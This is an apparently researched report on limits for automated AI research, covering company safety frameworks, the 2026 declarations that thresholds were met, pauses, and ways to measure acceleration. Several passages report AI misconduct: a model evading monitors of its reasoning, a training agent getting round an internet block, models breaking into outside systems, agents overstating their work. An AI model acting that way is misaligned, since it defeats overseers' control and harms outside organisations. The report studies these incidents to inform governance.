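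Telling the government helps only if the government can act. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. They also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that began when the paper appeared in April 2025 would not have most of them ready until after April 2027.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to some of the people such rules would bind. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or nonprofits.

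Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

The researchers were divided on red lines, however, and even supporters saw problems with them. One was that a precise line may not match the danger it is meant to mark. A developer could easily check whether a system scored 90% on some research test, but a system that passed might be useless at research, and one that failed might still be dangerous. Another problem was verification, which one company researcher called "a nightmare". A former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because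 it applies whatever the circumstances and nobody can negotiate an exception.

Participants disagreed most sharply about timing. One company researcher thought that AI might reach any line drawn now and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", so the ban would have done harm for nothing. Later events partly support him. A line drawn at "AI can do all the engineering" would have banned the agents behind the two rejected papers of 2026, although they could not yet do the research. Someone who wants a margin would reply that a line is *supposed* to come too early. Another participant saw both sides, since a line set too late is useless when people need it.

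Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as a duty to report how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed lines, often saying so without being asked. Reporting is a small burden and would help whatever happens. But it does not replace a limit if automated research moves as fast as some of them fear, because a government that learned in the first week that Fenwick had automated its research would still have to decide what to do and find the authority to do it.

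The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions, so people who never think about the subject were less likely to be included. They also used Claude, a product of one of the companies under discussion, to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

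### The argument in 2026

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signers soon passed 1,200.

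The letter places no line. As thezvi points out, it is a request to prepare for slowing down, not to slow down now. But it is specifically about automated AI development, so its signers agree that the world may need a way to slow that work down. Fortune (2026) quotes their assessment that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace. Every proposal for a line faces that difficulty, since each assumes that somebody could measure AI research and stop it.

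The signers' employers could slow down without any new tools, but any that did so alone would fall behind the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on even if both would rather stop. A rule that binds everyone removes the dilemma, provided each side can see that the others are obeying.

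In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised to match this. Outside evaluators are a form of transparency, which most of the interviewed researchers wanted anyway. To coordinate, the companies would have to agree on a pace, and so on some version of the earlier line, but no company can commit to that by itself.

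US President Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of limits. In September he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and later that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

His government had nevertheless restricted individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Officials can evidently act within weeks, but these measures dealt with who could use finished models, and a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

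A common argument against limits is that a country that stops will be overtaken. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that the same limit must apply to China. Someone who doubts that China would comply, or that inspectors could detect violations, can accept the estimate and conclude that the United States should not stop at all.

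People who think AI will transform society slowly have a different objection, which better inspections would not answer. They see little danger at the proposed line, so they think stopping there would give up benefits for little gain in safety. The MIRI draft would, as its authors admit, delay or prevent medicines and other useful products and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Because the draft gives the United States a veto over every decision of the Executive Council, it could not begin without the agreement of a president who has ruled out slowing AI development.

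## What do AI companies promise to do at this line, and what have they done?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and describes what it will do when a model gets near them. All three frameworks include automated AI research. Each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own models against them and can rewrite its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

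### Three companies, three measures

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of September 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised their wording since.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Compared with | What the company promises |
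|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers' work in 2024 | Stronger security, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months running | The pace of progress in 2024 | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
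| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | Security research, full logging, alignment checks and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost | Historical rates of progress | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

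OpenAI's Critical level has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist, since such a system could exist before it had sped up any research. The lagging indicator is the speed-up itself, and OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks.

At five times the pace of 2024, OpenAI would make 20 months' worth of progress in the four months it needed to confirm, using the lagging indicator, that the speed-up had lasted. The leading indicator could give earlier warning, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI is a better scientist than the best human scientists.

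If a company in a normal year uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Anthropic's measure, "double the rate of progress", would mean two such years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic points out that making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its speed.

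The companies' lines are therefore far apart. If AI made a company twice as fast, the company would cross Anthropic's line but remain well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's line would depend on what "substantially" means.

Anthropic has also changed its baseline. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the test was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July Anthropic was comparing progress with the fastest rate it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much, and with the rate it would expect without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

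In July Anthropic also decided that its threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing. If good ideas were running out, for example, progress might fall to half its old pace without AI but stay level with it. AI would then be doubling the pace of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the trend gives no reason to expect acceleration. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of an intelligence explosion. But a company in that position would still depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff could find the research just as hard to follow. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

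The frameworks are weaker on systems that resist being stopped. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, having decided that the original level did not justify the safeguards. Its current policy covers AI systems in sensitive positions that might commit sabotage, but Anthropic plans mainly to describe that risk in its reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-replication as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical level for it.

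### The first public model rated High

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. OpenAI called Astra the first model rated High for self-improvement that it was deploying "externally", which leaves open whether it already had such a model for internal use.

thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests:

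- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P:** it writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference program, with the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** it improves an already trained model at a particular task, on a fixed budget of time and computing power.
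- **MLE-Bench Revised:** it trains a model on data from a machine learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the result against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump but complains that OpenAI showed little curiosity about the scores that fell. He thinks the tests are good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model every day.

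All five tests measure engineering or debugging. They suit the High level, which is about having a good engineer as an assistant, but they would be much less useful for deciding whether a model had reached Critical. They don't involve choosing a research question or abandoning a bad idea, which is where the agents in the two rejected papers went wrong.

The two models are also closer than their ratings suggest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol comes within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, and many employees use it as their default model. Mowshowitz notes that the gap on OpenAI's general capability index is also very small. Astra may still be much better at research, but a company speeds up its research with all the models it runs. Rating models one at a time would miss the possibility that five copies of a slightly weaker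 model help as much as one copy of the stronger one.

In response to the High rating, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing, and limited who could use the more permissive versions of Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also links the extra monitoring to the rating.

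OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. In some tests, Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He gives OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High, but doubts that the company's measures "would be enough if it mattered most".

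### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's threshold caused more argument, because the company's own estimates were so close to it.

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had begun for reasons other than AI, but thought AI had since helped sustain it. METR, which had access to the private version, partly disagreed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

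The disagreement was narrow, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the line had not been crossed by July.

Anthropic's published estimates then rose. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a later card for a smaller Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including the company's newest unreleased models brought the figure to about 1.9. Part of that rise comes from including different models, so research may not have sped up by that much in a few weeks. Still, anyone who looked only at public models would have underestimated the pace.

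METR's main assessment followed on 5 November. It found that the pace had roughly doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic the same day. He is its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy, ETV Bharat reported. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

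The answer came five days later in a document for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
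- On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The last version also dropped a sentence in which Anthropic said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports the same change and adds that there is no evidence of a system that improves itself autonomously. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

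Anthropic has declared its line reached based only on what it expects. The day before the filing, it published a card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing all of the company's researchers. This is compatible with the declaration because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

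It is sensible for Anthropic to act on expectations, because if it waited for benchmark scores, the research behind them would already be months old. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and Zinner reports that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. The filing omits which future models Anthropic means, how much faster it expects research to become, and when.

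The consequences were modest, and none required Anthropic to stop its research. The company said it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including trouble caused by its own models. Anthropic also promises alignment checks, better testing of its safeguards and further risk reports with outside review.

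### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Before 2026, Anthropic promised more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the May 2025 version, it could store or release a new model only if the model was well short of the dangerous thresholds or the stronger safeguards were already in place.

Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one careful company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

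The policy now keeps two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors:

1. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can.

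That leaves out the situation in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, or nobody can tell. Late 2026 looks a lot like that. Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic does promise that at the research threshold it will pursue the goals on its published roadmap, whatever its rivals do.

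OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The argument against pausing while rivals continue gets stronger as research speeds up. A company that stops for six weeks while an equally good rival continues at the old pace falls six weeks behind. If AI has doubled the rival's pace, the company falls behind by what used to be twelve weeks of progress. This makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to escape, because each company has more reason to keep going just when a pause would be most useful.

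The argument depends on a careful company at the front making enough difference to justify the risk it adds. That may be true if its safety research helps everyone, or if the company persuades governments to act. Anthropic's staff and investors have obvious reasons to believe this whether or not it is true.

Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might drop some if others did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus. A critical reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether Anthropic broke promises and how much it benefited from people who had acted on them. For instance, an employee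 who joined because of the pledge, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, would have reason to feel misled.

In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under the third level's protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was nearing those thresholds, and these were missing.

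### What actually made companies stop

Companies did pause in 2026, several times, and mostly for reasons other than automated research.

OpenAI acted first, announcing in early August that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. It paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability as the two main reasons. The company added that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made better safeguards more urgent, so automated research may have been a background factor.

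OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met the definition and began releasing it in early September, with restrictions on its hacking skills.

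That is the best available precedent for what OpenAI might do if a model reached Critical for self-improvement. The pause lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own safeguards. This approach can work reasonably well for cybersecurity, because the company can refuse dangerous requests from customers. Refusing customers would not help with self-improvement, because the dangerous user is the company itself.

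In August, Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

In September OpenAI paused again, more broadly. An agent in a training run had got round a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

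These triggers have more to do with the second candidate for the earlier line, systems that resist control, than with the first, automated AI research. Part of the reason may be that a break-in has a date and a victim, so somebody at the company has to answer questions about it right away. By contrast, if research gets 5% faster every month, a company can discuss it for half a year without anybody having to decide anything.

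On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

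Anthropic also introduced a rule barring any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed delay slows the research loop proportionally more as the loop speeds up. Two weeks adds little if a new generation takes six months, but would double the time if AI shortened that to two weeks. Older models can keep working during the wait, so research does not stop altogether.

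The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared its threshold met. The policy did not require the delay, and Amodei's reported remarks don't show that the declaration caused it. He said that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and that it might be possible in the near future.

Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google DeepMind had supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express, but the six-week delay fell on Amodei's own company, and he called it "very substantial" in such a close race.

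### Companies as their own judges

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it, then inform the board. The board and a separate trust must also approve some decisions, such as going ahead on the grounds that others create risks anyway. Everyone who makes these decisions works for Anthropic or helps govern it.

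OpenAI and Anthropic assess their own systems, yet both admitted in November 2026 that they had reached a line. Anthropic did so just before the planned sale of its shares. These admissions restricted the companies little, because OpenAI could still release its model and Anthropic could still do its research. A better test will come if a company has to declare that it has reached a line that obliges it to stop. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity is mildly encouraging on this point, since its framework attaches the strictest demands to that level.

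Outside evaluators make self-assessment more credible. METR does not accept payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, which readers could not have worked out from the public version. Anthropic made its determination within a week, but has not said that METR's findings prompted it.

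But the evaluators were there by invitation, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what they published. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is a good one if you worry about an intelligence explosion, but the redactions still leave the public having to trust either the company or the evaluator on the most important question.

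The policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it expects to build, not any current model, so it is unclear whether the requirement already applies.

Anthropic agrees that this should not be the long-term arrangement. In its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In June 2026 it also asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

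Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks handing the decision to a regulator would be worse. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. An agency could be captured or wrong, but a company judging itself can also be wrong, and it falls behind its rivals whenever it decides it has gone too far.

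## Can the approach to the line be measured in advance?

A limit on automated AI research helps only if somebody notices that a company is approaching it. The research happens inside the company, so evaluators and the companies themselves watch for signs. Roughly in the order they appear, these are scores on research tests, the length of the tasks AI can complete, the share of coding and research AI does, how much faster individual researchers work, and the pace of the whole laboratory.

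The pace of the laboratory's research matters most for an intelligence explosion, and it is the last sign to change. The earlier signs would leave more time to act, but none reliably predicts the next.

### Why a gain on a test may not speed up the laboratory

Suppose Fenwick, the imaginary laboratory, gets a model that lets its researchers write code twice as fast. Coding had taken up 40% of a researcher's week, so a week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of a week, and each researcher is 1.25 times as fast. Fenwick as a whole gains less, because its researchers still wait for chips to run their experiments. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for one third, the pace of research rises by only about 8% (1.25^(1/3) ≈ 1.08).

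Even a model that wrote code instantly would speed Fenwick up by only 19%. But the maximum speedup rises as people do less of the research, from tenfold when they do a tenth of it to a hundredfold when they do a hundredth. A modest improvement on the last few tasks might barely change a test score, yet could matter more than all the earlier improvements.

Tests also overstate AI ability in a simpler way. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests.

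### Longer tasks, weak judgment

METR's time horizon is the best-known early sign. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. By May 2026 the best model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

On 20 November METR published an update with longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing three people on a month-long task uses three months of skilled work, so evaluators increasingly have to estimate how long a task would take, and the scale then depends on those estimates.

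The other difficulty is that the most important research tasks, unlike most coding and mathematics tasks, have no answer key. It may take months to learn whether someone chose a good research direction, and people may disagree even then.

METR's update therefore included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had worked on the experiment with the two rejected papers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

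Data from inside the companies also suggest that benchmarks run ahead of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, months after a rival's model had managed 16-hour tasks on METR's benchmark. Their success rate also varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

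In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied, and he thinks the gap is widening. If he is right, people have more time before full automation than benchmarks suggest.

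Naam's case is good on the level of success but less secure on the trend, because four months is a short period and the success rate on the longer tasks almost tripled over seven months. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses, since they rely on estimates of how long each task would have taken a person. Still, a company's record of which real tasks its agents finish is probably a better early sign than a public benchmark, because it includes messy tasks.

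### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic has published two measures of how much of its work Claude does, one of which is the amount of code its engineers merge. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

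Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. He assumed that AI-written code is as good, line for line, as the old code and applied standard economic models. In all of them, the speed-up from coding agents was above 2. In the simplest kind of model, eight times the code raises output by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is coding's share of the job. That factor is 2 if coding is a third of the job and 1.7 if it is a quarter, so the conclusion depends on a number that outsiders don't know. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

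The other measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues cite the same rise but date its start to March.

This is closer to what a limit on automated research would have to measure. Unlike a count of lines of code, it distinguishes a model that types what a researcher has decided from one that makes the decisions within a task. The speed of the rise is also informative, because a company that goes from almost nothing to a quarter in six months might soon reach a half.

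But Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or believe an agent's account of what it did, and agents do exaggerate. If Anthropic switched to a newer rating model, the share could change even though the work had not. An outside evaluator could check the ratings with little effort by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

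A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks in which Claude only assists.

### How much faster is each researcher?

The obvious way to measure how AI affects people's speed is to choose at random which tasks they do with it and which without. METR did this in 2025 with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

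METR tried again with newer tools but reported in February that the method was becoming unreliable (METR, 2026). Developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it, so the study was probably missing the heaviest users. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, made this worse. Some developers also said that they now chose tasks that suited AI.

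Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two gains can differ because people also use AI for tasks that would not have been worth the time without it, such as building a dashboard in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken a day.

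In its February risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models were far from automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

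OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Clymer and colleagues had proposed that most research counts as automated once losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the staff. By that test, OpenAI's researchers think they are close to the threshold, although the trade they were asked about was hypothetical.

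On 30 November METR published a pilot of another method. According to the Spanish version of METR's list of research notes, all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

This design solves two of the earlier problems. Everyone gets an AI, so heavy users have less reason to stay away, and nobody can choose tasks that suit the AI. But the design measures only how much better one model is than another, so METR has to chain such comparisons together to estimate the gain over working without AI. Agents also already do well at problems like minimising the running time of one script, so the result could overstate how much a better model helps a researcher who is deciding what to study next.

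### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside attempt so far to measure the pace of a whole laboratory. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. It describes data on each stage of training, the computing power each one used, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) adds staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

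The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the result quoted in The Indian Express.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of calculation. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from other laboratories, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found, which would make its own trend steeper without moving the frontier much faster.

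METR listed further reasons for doubt. Its finding applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison.

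Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model put their productivity, on average, at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The two figures are closer than they seem, because under Fenwick's assumption that labour carries one third of the weight, a true twelvefold gain for every researcher would make the laboratory about 2.3 times as fast. But not everyone had the best model, and people have overestimated such gains before.

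METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is somewhat reassuring that the evidence moved METR's team away from what they had believed. Anthropic's analysis was also close to METR's. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two times and said this was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

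Because of Anthropic's redactions, few others can check any of this. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

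### Crediting AI with the speed-up

A faster pace does not show that AI caused it. Anthropic could also have bought more chips or hired more people.

METR could largely rule out additional chips as the cause of the acceleration by comparing growth rates. If a company quadruples its training compute every year, its models improve by about the same amount each year. Training compute could explain faster improvement only if it had also started to grow faster. METR checked whether this had happened at Anthropic and was confident that it did not explain the acceleration. The same reasoning applies to staff. It does not rule out every effect of chips, because a company could also speed up progress by using them to run more experiments.

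Progress that compute and staff cannot explain might be due to AI, but it might also be due to a good new idea or better training problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started building "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new way of training models is a more natural explanation for that acceleration than help from the weak coding assistants of the time. One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration.

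METR tentatively estimates, from judgment as well as data, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would then be about 1.18, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. Anthropic's pace may therefore have almost doubled even though AI alone has not doubled it. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling plausibly due to AI, so small differences like this can decide whether it has been crossed.

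### A number for comparing laboratories

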